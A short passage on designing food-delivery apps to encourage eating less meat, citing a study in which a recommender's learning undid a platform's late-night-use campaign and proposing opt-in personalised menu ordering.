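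Any such app should check what its recommender learns from the change. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that tried to reduce late-night use by showing people clips of celebrities telling them to go to bed. Late-night use rose by almost 15%. The researchers attribute this to the recommender, which learned from the reminders how much some users liked celebrity videos and then showed them more, even after the campaign had ended. A delivery app could make a similar mistake if it promoted a bean burger to Martin, learned from his order that he likes burgers, and put beef ones at the top of his screen the next week.

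Unlike a canteen, an app can show different customers different menus. It could ask customers once whether they want help eating less meat, and reorder the dishes only for those who say yes. Martin would then see the bean burger first, while his neighbour, ordering from the same restaurant, would still see the sausages first.
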